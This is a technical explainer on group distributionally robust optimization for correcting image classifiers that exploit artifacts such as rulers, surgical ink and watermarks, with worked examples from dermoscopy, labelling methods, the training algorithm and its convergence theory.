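# Group distributionally robust optimization with artifact-defined groups

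## How an artifact splits a dataset into groups

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains a classifier to perform well on every predefined group in its data, not only on the data as a whole. Researchers can use it to correct image classifiers that rely on an artifact. An artifact here is a visible trace of how someone made or handled an image that is not evidence for what the image shows, such as a ruler beside a mole, a surgeon's ink mark or a photographer's watermark.

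An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or benign lesion. Developers train it on thousands of images with known classes, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match those classes. Nothing in this procedure separates features of the lesion from features of the photograph. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside suspicious moles, rulers will appear more often in the training images of melanoma, and the ruler will help to predict the class. This link is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold where people later use the classifier. For example, it would not hold at a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler.

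### Documented cases

In a much-cited case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier, an older type that used hand-designed image features, recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. Heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a decision, showed that for some horse pictures those pixels lay mostly on a source tag in the lower left corner, not on the horse. About one fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" output significantly, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. The pictures came from Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*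 (2019), neither the organisers of the challenge nor its participants noticed this for many years. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network that Lapuschkin's team had fine-tuned on the same images. Models trained on the same images can therefore differ in whether they use an artifact, so finding one in the data is only a reason to test a model.

The medical cases are more worrying, and most concern dermoscopy, the photography of skin lesions through a lit magnifier. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. With the marks, specificity, the share of benign lesions correctly classed as benign, fell from 84.1%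 to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas caught, rose from 95.7% to 100%, so the ink pushed the output only toward melanoma. The researchers suggest as a possible cause that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, but they did not check this.

Rulers had a similar effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added scale bars of six designs to images of 130 lesions, so the versions of each image differed only in the scale bar. The network's specificity was 87.9% without a scale bar and fell to between 43.9% and 0% with four of the six designs. At 0%, the network flagged every benign lesion as melanoma. The other two designs caused no significant drop.

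These networks date from the late 2010s, and more recent work has examined large multimodal models, which take text and images and answer in words. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023. Their analysis of its internal activations suggested that blue and purple skin markings raised the probability it gave to "malignant", and they confirmed this by adding dots in these colors to generated pictures of plain skin. When the prompt contained worked examples, the dots still had an effect on darker skin but no longer on lighter skin. The method needs access to a model's internals, so the result does not extend to commercial models, but it shows that reliance on ink persisted in a newer type of model.

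### Why ordinary training leads to the artifact

The example used throughout is an invented dataset of 10,000 skin images, 1,000 of melanomas and 9,000 of benign lesions. A ruler appears in 800 of the melanoma images and 450 of the benign ones.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average loss over all training images. The loss is a penalty on each prediction. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

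Consider a model that cannot extract anything from the images. The best it can do is give every image a 10% probability of melanoma, and its average loss is 0.325. Now let the model detect rulers and nothing else. Of the 1,250 images with a ruler, 64% show a melanoma; of the 8,750 without one, 2.3% do. A model that outputs these two probabilities has an average loss of 0.177. The ruler alone has removed almost half of the loss, without any information about the lesion. The errors that remain fall very unevenly:

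| Group | Images | Loss per image, model using only the ruler | Accuracy of "ruler means melanoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 800 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 200 | 3.78 | 0% |
| Benign, ruler | 450 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Benign, no ruler | 8,550 | 0.02 | 100% |

The 200 melanomas without a ruler have by far the highest loss, but they make up only 2% of the images, so they add only 0.076 to the average loss.

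A model may learn to rely on the ruler because a ruler is much easier to detect than the irregular borders and pigment of a melanoma, even though a model that recognised melanomas perfectly would reach zero loss without it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as simplicity bias, meaning that when several cues predict the class, neural networks tend to pick up the ones that are easy to fit, such as watermarks and background textures. Images that break the pattern do little to correct this, because a large network can memorise a few hundred of them individually and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

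Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, showed in a controlled experiment that an artifact's influence on a network depends on the training data. They inserted an artificial microscope-lens artifact into a chosen percentage of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a public dermoscopy collection, and trained ten networks as the percentage rose from 0 to 90. For each network, they estimated how much of the variation in its final output was associated with each of 18 known concepts (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses). The inserted artifact's share was about 0% in the network trained without it and reached 43% across the series. Because the experimenters planted the artifact, its link with melanoma in the training images probably explains the increase.

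### Groups and accuracies

The table above already divides the data into the groups that Group DRO needs. Each image has a class and an artifact label, which records whether the artifact is present. A group is the set of all images with the same class and artifact label. The number of groups is the number of classes times the number of possible artifact labels, so two classes and one artifact give four groups. Minority groups are small groups in which the artifact label points to the wrong class. In the example, these are the 200 melanomas without a ruler and the 450 benign lesions with one.

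Average accuracy is accuracy over all images in their original proportions. The rule "ruler means melanoma" classifies 800 + 8,550 = 9,350 images correctly, an average accuracy of 93.5%. The rule "always benign" would score 90%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. For the ruler rule it is 0%, which occurs in two groups. Average group accuracy, which counts each group equally, is 50% for the ruler rule.

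Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. A classifier that ignored the ruler and was right 88% of the time in every group would have an average accuracy 5.5 points lower than the ruler rule, even though the ruler rule misses every melanoma photographed without a ruler. Testing on held-out images from the same collection does not solve this, because those images contain the same correlation in the same proportions. Delzer and Bender say this is why reliance on a shortcut can persist through both model selection and the usual evaluation.

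The example has about the right number of rulers, but its link between rulers and melanoma is much stronger than usual. Rulers appear in 12.5% of the invented images. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) found them in 3,445 of the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, or 13.6%, and found ink in 621. The correlation coefficient between ruler and melanoma is 0.68 in the invented data. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) found only modest correlations between malignancy and seven artifacts, which were labelled by hand in 2,594 images from ISIC 2018 and 872 from a teaching atlas. The direction of the link can also differ between collections. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023) cites earlier work on ISIC 2020 in which rulers were associated with benign lesions. There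 are stronger cases, such as the coloured patches that *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes on about half of the benign images in an ISIC dataset and on none of the cancers.

Although the correlations were modest, networks could still use the surroundings of the lesion to predict the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues trained a network on images in which a black box hid the lesion and at least 70% of the picture. It still achieved an area under the ROC curve of 71.1%, where guessing would score 50%. When they also replaced everything outside the lesion with the same averaged background, the score fell to 59.8%. They suggest that networks may combine several weak cues or, more probably in their view, exploit differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see. The ruler may therefore be one of several shortcuts, and groups based on the ruler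 address only that one.

### Two standard test datasets

Much of the evidence on Group DRO comes from two image datasets on which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method.

Sagawa and colleagues built the first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background is the artifact. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 are in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. In the validation set (for choosing settings) and the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. This gives enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups, but it makes tuning easier than it would be in practice, where the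 validation images usually have the same skew as the training images. To report average accuracy, they weight the group accuracies by the training proportions.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spuriously correlated attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. This group makes up under 1% of the data, a smaller share than the smallest group in Waterbirds, but it contains about 25 times as many images.

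With ordinary training and standard settings, a ResNet50 (a widely used image network) reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%. The two datasets reproduce the statistical problem, but landscapes and gender are not artifacts like rulers or watermarks, so these results are only indirect evidence about medical images.

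### What retraining by groups assumes

The approach requires someone to identify the artifact first, which can be hard. In Lapuschkin's study, the neural network that did not rely on the copyright tags still recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when they grouped the heatmaps by computer. Group DRO in its basic form also needs an artifact label for every training image, but the trained classifier takes only the image as input.

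Sagawa and colleagues also assume that new data will be a mixture of the same groups in unknown proportions. Accuracy on new data is then a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it can never be lower than the accuracy of the worst group. This is why Group DRO trains on the loss of the worst group. The ruler rule shows how much accuracy can vary with the proportions when accuracy in the worst group is low. If 10% of lesions are still melanomas, the rule would be right 90% of the time in a clinic that never uses rulers, but it would miss every melanoma. In a clinic that always uses rulers, it would call every lesion a melanoma and be right 10% of the time.

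The guarantee covers changes in how common each group is, but not changes in how the images within a group look, for instance after a hospital buys a different camera. The scale-bar experiment by Winkler and colleagues suggests that the appearance of the artifact itself also matters, since some scale-bar designs sharply reduced the network's specificity and others left it almost intact. A classifier that has learned to ignore the rulers in its training images may still react to a ruler with a new design.

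## Labelling the artifact and counting the groups

Few image collections come with the artifact labels that Group DRO needs. Rane and colleagues note that these labels often exist for only a few hundred images. Developers can produce the missing labels by inspecting the images, by training a second classifier to recognise the artifact, or by sorting the heatmaps of the classifier they want to correct.

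### Labelling by hand

In their 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues labelled 3,466 images by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink, and patches stuck to the skin. This required about 24,000 yes-or-no judgements. Labelling all 25,331 images of ISIC 2019 the same way would require about 177,000.

Hand labels also need a clear definition of the artifact and a record of which images someone has checked. The annotations that Rane and colleagues used for ISIC 2019 mark a ruler in only 260 images, while Wegley and colleagues found rulers in 3,445. The smaller set is probably incomplete or covers only some kinds of ruler. Treating its missing labels as "no ruler" could put about 3,000 images in the wrong group.

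### Training a classifier for each artifact

It takes less work to label a subset by hand, train a small classifier to detect the artifact, and apply it to the remaining images. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues did this for ISIC 2019 in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022). They used the 2020 hand labels for ISIC 2018 to train seven classifiers, one per artifact. Each was an Inception-v4, a standard image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. They then used these classifiers to label the larger collection.

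The 2020 study had already tested such classifiers on images from the same collection, where the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 98.2% for rulers, 97.8% for ink and 85.3% for gel bubbles. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random image with the artifact a higher score than a random image without it. When Bissoto and colleagues applied the same classifiers to the teaching atlas, the AUC fell to 70.3% for rulers and 75.7% for ink. The 2022 paper mentions that rulers in the atlas have a different style, which may explain part of the drop. The labelled subset should therefore include images from every source in the full dataset.

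Even a good artifact classifier can assign many images to a small group by mistake. Suppose a ruler classifier is right for 95% of the images with a ruler and 95% of those without. In the invented dataset of 10,000 images, it would detect the ruler in about 428 of the 450 benign images that have one. It would also mislabel 5% of the 8,550 benign images without a ruler, which is about another 428. Half of the group "benign, ruler" would therefore be images without a ruler. The group "melanoma, no ruler" would have 230 images, 40 of which have a ruler.

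A person can repair much of this by checking only the images that the classifier assigns to the two minority groups, about 1,085 in this example. This removes the misassigned images from both groups but does not recover the roughly 30 minority images that the classifier assigned to other groups. The errors may also depend on the class. If rulers mostly accompany melanomas in the labelled subset, the ruler classifier can learn to predict a ruler from the lesion's appearance, and it will fail most often on the minority groups. Developers should measure its errors separately for melanomas and benign lesions.

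Newer models can score images for artifacts, but someone would still have to label a few hundred images to choose the score above which an artifact counts as present. *Derm1M* (2025) presents DermLIP, a model trained on skin images paired with text, which can score how well an image matches a written concept such as "ruler". The paper compares it with MONET, an earlier model of the same kind, by showing the ten dermoscopic images that each model scored highest for each artifact. The top ten do not show how many images with rulers rank lower or where to set the threshold.

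### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, requires no artifact labels at the start. It takes a classifier that has already learned the shortcut and sorts the images by the pixels that the classifier relied on. The steps are:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure starts from the classifier's output score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, a neuron's share of the score passes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The shares of all the pixels add up to the output score.
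2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size, which makes the later steps faster and statistically easier.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is. A common formula is sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps written as lists of numbers and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical heatmaps score 1 and very different ones score near 0. It is common to keep only each heatmap's links to its nearest neighbours and set the rest to 0.
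4. Build the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S. Here I is the identity matrix, S holds the similarities, and D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every heatmap a few new coordinates, in which strongly linked heatmaps lie close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means can then separate them.
5. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate clusters, L would have exactly four eigenvalues of zero. Real clusters are less clean, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called the eigengap.
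6. Inspect the images in each cluster and decide which clusters reflect the artifact. A two-dimensional map of the heatmaps, made with a method such as t-SNE, can help.

For the horse photographs described earlier, SpRAy produced four clusters. In one the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it relied on a source tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. To get an artifact label, someone has to recognise that these two clusters show the same artifact and merge them. Because the clusters are based on what the classifier used, a picture with a tag may still fall in the "horse and rider" cluster if the rider contributed more to the decision.

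Delzer and Bender tried to obtain group labels this way on five datasets and found it laborious. The choice of network layer mattered most. For background brightness, a simple artifact, heatmaps from a middle layer separated the groups better than those from the second-to-last layer, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. Four automatic clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers had to draw cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps, using a program called ViRelAy. Sometimes the clusters followed the wrong feature, as in a set of tissue images where SpRAy picked out a black bar across a few pictures instead of the colour cast the researchers were looking for. For some datasets they found no usable labels at all, and where they did, the labels ranged from almost perfect to mostly wrong in a small group. Delzer and Bender doubt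 that someone who did not already know the artifact could have reproduced their better results.

In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) had more success with automatic clustering. They clustered the heatmaps of all classes together, used the eigengap to choose the number of clusters, and crossed the clusters with the class labels to form groups. Retraining with these groups raised worst-group accuracy well above that of ordinary training on several datasets, and k-means also gave reasonable results. The difference probably comes from the data. Most of Delzer and Bender's datasets had only ten images in each minority group, and they suspect that the extreme differences in group size made the algorithms fail. Chakraborty and colleagues clustered validation images, which in Waterbirds are evenly divided between the two backgrounds.

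Delzer and Bender know of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand, but the per-artifact classifiers of Bissoto and colleagues are an alternative when people can see and name the artifact. The errors of these classifiers are also easier to measure than SpRAy's. SpRAy is more useful earlier, when nobody knows which artifact the model relies on.

### How finely to divide the data

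Developers must decide which of the labelled artifacts define the groups. Each additional yes-or-no artifact doubles the number of possible groups. Bissoto and colleagues used all seven artifacts in their 2022 study, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, or 256 possible groups when each combination is split into melanoma and benign. One group, for example, holds the benign lesions with dark corners and a ruler but none of the other five artifacts. Just over 90 groups contained any training images, and the researchers trained only on those. With 12,360 training images, these groups had about 135 images each on average, and many must have had far fewer.

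They believe that such fine groups made Group DRO less sensitive to the choice of training settings, but they do not base this on a comparison with coarser groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared different groupings and found that results stayed similar as the subgroups became finer. However, Delzer and Bender point out that using several artifacts splits the data into ever smaller groups, whose few images may no longer represent the group as a whole.

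Merging all artifacts into a single "any artifact" label avoids small groups but can hide correlations between individual artifacts and the diagnosis. In a random split of the data that Bissoto and colleagues used, the correlation with melanoma was about +0.14 for rulers and −0.14 for patches. These correlations would largely cancel out in a merged label, so the group sizes would show little sign of a problem even though a classifier could still exploit both. Merging is safer for artifacts that correlate with the same class.

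The groups should use the same classes as the classifier's output. Ink had a correlation of only 0.02 with melanoma in the same data, but it may still matter when a classifier has to choose among several diagnoses. In the talk *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) cited results from the 2019 ISIC challenge, where classifiers had to do this. They recognised 70% of melanomas on average but only 53% of those with pen marks. In the training data, pen marks were more common on two other conditions, actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma, a link that a table with only "melanoma" and "benign" would miss.

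Developers may want equal accuracy across groups that the artifact doesn't define, such as men and women when the classifier's shortcut is a ruler. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* found that grouping by class and the spuriously correlated attribute could reduce gaps between other subgroups far more than grouping by those subgroups directly. This is a reason to start with the artifact that is most strongly linked to the class and has been shown to change the classifier's output. A second artifact is worth adding if the resulting eight groups (for two classes) are still large enough to train and test on.

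### Where to cut a continuous artifact

Many artifacts vary in degree. Hair may cover a few pixels or half the lesion, and a watermark may be faint or solid. Sorting such images into groups requires a threshold. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to every image in a set of portraits, with an opacity between 0 (invisible) and 1 (solid), and counted it as present above 0.5. An image with opacity 0.51 therefore shares a group with an image whose watermark is solid, while an almost identical image at 0.49 belongs to the other group. In a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, where follicle size was the misleading feature, many images lay close to the boundary between "small" and "large".

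There is no particular reason to put the cut at the midpoint of the scale. If a watermark at opacity 0.2 already strongly affects the classifier's output, a cut at 0.5 leaves many misleading images in the group that is supposed to be free of the artifact. If developers can add the artifact digitally, they can raise its strength step by step and put the cut where the output begins to change. A third level such as "faint" would separate the doubtful cases but increase the number of groups from four to six.

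### The group table

Before training, developers should count the images of each group in the training, validation and test sets. The table below shows these counts for the invented dataset, with 80% of each group used for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a test accuracy of 80%.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Margin of error |
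|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 640 | 80 | 80 | ±9 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 160 | 20 | 20 | ±18 |
| Benign, ruler | 360 | 45 | 45 | ±12 |
| Benign, no ruler | 6,840 | 855 | 855 | ±3 |

The dataset has 10,000 images, but the accuracy on melanomas without a ruler is calculated from only 20 of them. The problem is much worse in smaller datasets. In most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender built, a minority group had eight training images and two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Their follicle dataset had 1,507 images, but the smallest group had only 117, with 93 in the training set and 24 left for validation and testing combined.

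A purely random split can leave a set with few or no images from a small group. If the validation set takes a tenth of the data, there is a 12% chance that it contains none of the images from a group of 20. Splitting separately within each class does not prevent this, because the artifact can still be unevenly distributed. Rane and colleagues split ISIC 2019 by diagnosis in this way, which was enough for their purpose, but only about 18 of their 184 images with a band-aid would go to the test set, spread over several diagnoses. Sorting the images into groups first and then dividing each group keeps the split even. All photographs of one patient should stay in the same set, since otherwise the test set would include lesions used in training.

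The training, validation and test shares can differ between groups. Dividing the 200 melanomas without a ruler into 100, 50 and 50 would reduce the margin of error from 18 to 11 points, but it would take 60 training images from the group that most needs them. Bissoto and colleagues decided against a validation set with equal numbers of every artifact, arguing that nobody can know at training time what perfectly unbiased data would look like. That objection applies to averages over the whole validation set. Accuracy within a group does not depend on the size of the other groups, so developers can move extra minority images into the validation and test sets, as long as they weight the groups by their original proportions when reporting average accuracy.

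If a classifier supplied the artifact labels, a person should check them in the validation and test sets, which in the example means looking at 2,000 images. Without that check, about half of the test images in the group "benign, ruler" would have no ruler, so the accuracy measured for that group would largely reflect accuracy on ordinary benign lesions.

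## Training on the worst group: the Group DRO objective and algorithm

Once every training image is assigned to a group, Group DRO can minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss used in ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues derive Group DRO from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the least favourable distribution in a chosen set.

### From all mixtures to a single group

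Let θ be the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Earlier sections called them weights, but in this section the groups have weights too. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss in group g, and let m be the number of groups.

Sagawa and colleagues' set of possible distributions contains every mixture of the groups. If group g makes up a share q_g of a mixture, the loss on that mixture is the mean of the group losses weighted by these shares. Training for the worst mixture therefore means solving

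min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

As with accuracy, no mixture can do worse than the worst group. The worst mixture is therefore that group alone, and the objective simplifies to

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

In the ruler example, the worst case might be an imaginary clinic where every lesion is a melanoma and nobody uses a ruler. Sagawa and colleagues avoided broader sets of distributions, such as all those within some distance of the training data, because these can make a model too pessimistic. Hu and colleagues (2018) had already proposed using groups for label shift, meaning changes in how common each class is, and Oren and colleagues (2019) had proposed it for language models whose text comes from different sources.

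The new objective removes the advantage of relying on the ruler. The model from the first section that detects only rulers has an average loss of 0.177, but its worst group has a loss of 3.78. A model that gives every image a 50% probability of melanoma has a loss of 0.69 in all four groups, which is worse on average but much better in the worst group. A model that uses only the ruler cannot get its worst-group loss below 0.69, because raising the probability of melanoma for images with a ruler lowers the loss for the melanomas among them but raises the loss for the benign lesions above 0.69. The model has to use the lesion itself to reduce the worst-group loss further. As a side effect, the outputs no longer match real frequencies, since only 10% of the lesions in the example are melanomas. They need to be recalibrated before they can be read as probabilities.

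### The algorithm

Calculating the exact loss of every group before each training step would require a pass through all the images. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues works with small random samples instead, and keeps a running weight q_g for each group. It starts from an initial network, usually a pretrained one, and typically from equal group weights of 1/m. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group g at random, with the same chance for each group, and draw a training image from it.
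2. Compute the current model's loss ℓ on that image.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where the step size η_q sets how fast the group weights change. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
4. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This lowers the weights of the groups that were not drawn.
5. Change the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ. Here η_θ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

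Small groups benefit from steps 1 and 5. With 160 training images of melanomas without a ruler and 6,840 of benign lesions without one, each image in the first group is sampled about 43 times as often as each image in the second. The group weight then increases or reduces this difference, depending on the losses.

In practice, developers use batches of images. If a batch contains images from every group, all the group weights can change at once. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, a study of speech recognition in many languages, write this update as

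q_g ← q_g exp(η_q L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η_q L_h),

where L_g is now the average loss of the group's images in the batch and the sum runs over all groups. The next table works through one update for the ruler example, with equal starting weights of 0.25 and a step size of 0.5.

| Group | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 1.6 | 2.23 | 0.37 |
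| Benign, ruler | 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| Benign, no ruler | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.18 |

The algorithm then updates the parameters to reduce the weighted loss, which is 0.89 with the new weights and was 0.70 with equal ones. If the losses never changed, ten such updates would bring the weight of melanomas without a ruler to 97%. Normally the extra emphasis lowers that group's loss, so its weight grows more slowly or begins to fall. A step size of 0.5 is far larger than usual. Bartelds and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.0001, and at 0.001 the same shift would take 5,000 updates.

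Batches should contain similar numbers of images from each group. A batch of 128 images drawn in the original proportions would have, on average, only two or three melanomas without a ruler. About one batch in 13 would have none, so there would be no loss with which to update that group's weight. Drawing evenly gives 32 images per group.

### Why the weights change gradually

Because the worst mixture is a single group, an algorithm can train at each step only on the group with the highest loss. The earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues did this, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

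One likely reason for updating the weights gradually is that group losses from a batch are noisy. Suppose the next batch contains easy melanomas without a ruler, so their measured loss is 0.8 instead of 1.6. The benign lesions with a ruler, at 0.9, would then be the worst group, and training only on the worst group would switch entirely to them. With gradual updates, the weights after this batch would be 0.41 for the melanomas without a ruler and 0.30 for the benign lesions with one, so both groups would continue to influence training. If the weights start equal, a group's weight is proportional to exp(η_q × the sum of its losses so far), and over many updates, chance errors in single batches partly cancel out in that sum.

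The group weights add very little computation. Sagawa and colleagues report that run time differed by less than 5% from that of ordinary training for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data).

### Convergence

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss if the loss is a convex function of the parameters. Convex means that the loss at any point between two parameter settings is never above the straight line connecting their losses, so the function has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. The proof also requires limits on the size of the loss (B_ℓ), its gradient (B_∇) and the parameters (B_Θ). After T steps, the expected error is then at most

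2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T).

The error is the worst-group loss of the averaged model minus the lowest worst-group loss that any model of this type can achieve. The averaged model's parameters are the mean of all the parameter values visited during training. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

Results of this kind come from treating training as a game in which one player chooses θ to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses q to raise it. A player's regret is how much worse its choices turned out than the best single choice in hindsight. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error of the averaged solution is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. Gradient steps for θ and exponential updates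 for q both make average regret shrink towards zero, so the error does too.

The factor m in the bound is larger than necessary. Sagawa and colleagues' analysis requires on the order of m² log m/ε² samples to reach an error of ε. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to m log m/ε² by drawing one sample from every group at each step, much like the batch update above. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the high variance of the gradients when the algorithm draws one group at a time uniformly at random. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) proposed drawing groups in proportion to their weights q instead, and proved that any method needs at least on the order of m/ε² samples. Zhang and colleagues accept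 this lower bound but found that the analysis of the algorithm does not fully account for how each step depends on earlier random draws. They reached the same m log m/ε² with a different algorithm that also uses one sample per step.

These differences matter little with four groups, but they could matter with the roughly 90 groups that Bissoto and colleagues formed from seven artifacts. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that fewer samples are enough when only a few groups can ever be the worst, which is plausible for groups defined by artifacts.

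None of these guarantees covers a deep network, because its loss is not convex in its parameters. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) notes that Sagawa and colleagues proved convergence for convex problems and then applied the algorithm to neural networks. According to *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), plain alternating gradient steps are not guaranteed to reach an optimum without convexity or some other special structure. Developers also normally keep the network from one point in training instead of averaging all the networks visited. The case for using the algorithm on deep networks therefore rests on experiments. The theory fits better when developers retrain only the network's last layer, since the usual classification loss is convex in that layer's parameters.

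Convergence on the training objective does not ensure accuracy on new images. Unless regularization prevents it, a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves Group DRO with nothing to correct.

### The group adjustment

A small group usually has a larger gap between its loss on training images and its loss on new ones, because a network can memorise a few images more easily than thousands. Ideally, training would minimize the largest value of L_g + δ_g, where δ_g is this gap, but nobody knows the gap during training. Sagawa and colleagues replace it with a rough estimate that depends only on the group's number of training images, n_g:

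min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g].

The developer chooses the constant C. The square root follows the general form of theoretical bounds on the gap, so a group with four times as many images gets half the adjustment. If all 10,000 images of the ruler example were training images, C = 2 would give these values:

| Group | Images | Adjustment at C = 2 | Loss plus adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
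| Melanoma, ruler | 800 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 200 | 0.14 | 1.74 |
| Benign, ruler | 450 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Benign, no ruler | 8,550 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The adjustment does not depend on the parameters, so it changes only the group weights, not the gradient of any image's loss. Using the adjusted losses in the update above would raise the new weight of melanomas without a ruler from 0.37 to 0.38. This change is small, but it recurs at every update. If training continued until the smallest and largest groups had the same adjusted loss, the smallest group's training loss would be 0.12 lower than the largest's. In ordinary training the same term would have no effect, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

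### Settings to choose

Besides the groups and the network, a developer has to choose at least six settings. The values below are the ones Sagawa and colleagues used for ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, except for the group step size, which comes from Bartelds and colleagues' speech experiments.

| Setting | What it controls | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η_θ | Size of the parameter steps | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
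| Group step size η_q | How fast the group weights change | 0.0001 or 0.001 |
| Batch size | Noise in the group losses | 128 |
| ℓ2 penalty λ | Strength of the penalty on large parameters | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Number of epochs | How closely the network can fit the training images | 1 to 300 |
| Adjustment constant C | Extra attention to small groups | 0 to 5 |

These settings interact. Sagawa and colleagues had to adjust the learning rate to the strength of the penalty, and used the highest rate at which training remained stable. The learning rate also depends on how batches are made. If each batch comes from a single group, step 5 multiplies its loss by a weight that averages only 1/m. Bartelds and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by the number of groups, so they can keep the learning rate they tuned for their baseline model.

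Testing every combination of just three penalties, six values of C and two group step sizes takes 36 training runs. Sagawa and colleagues tested different values of C at only one penalty per dataset, so that Group DRO would not gain an unfair advantage from having more settings to tune. They chose among these models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

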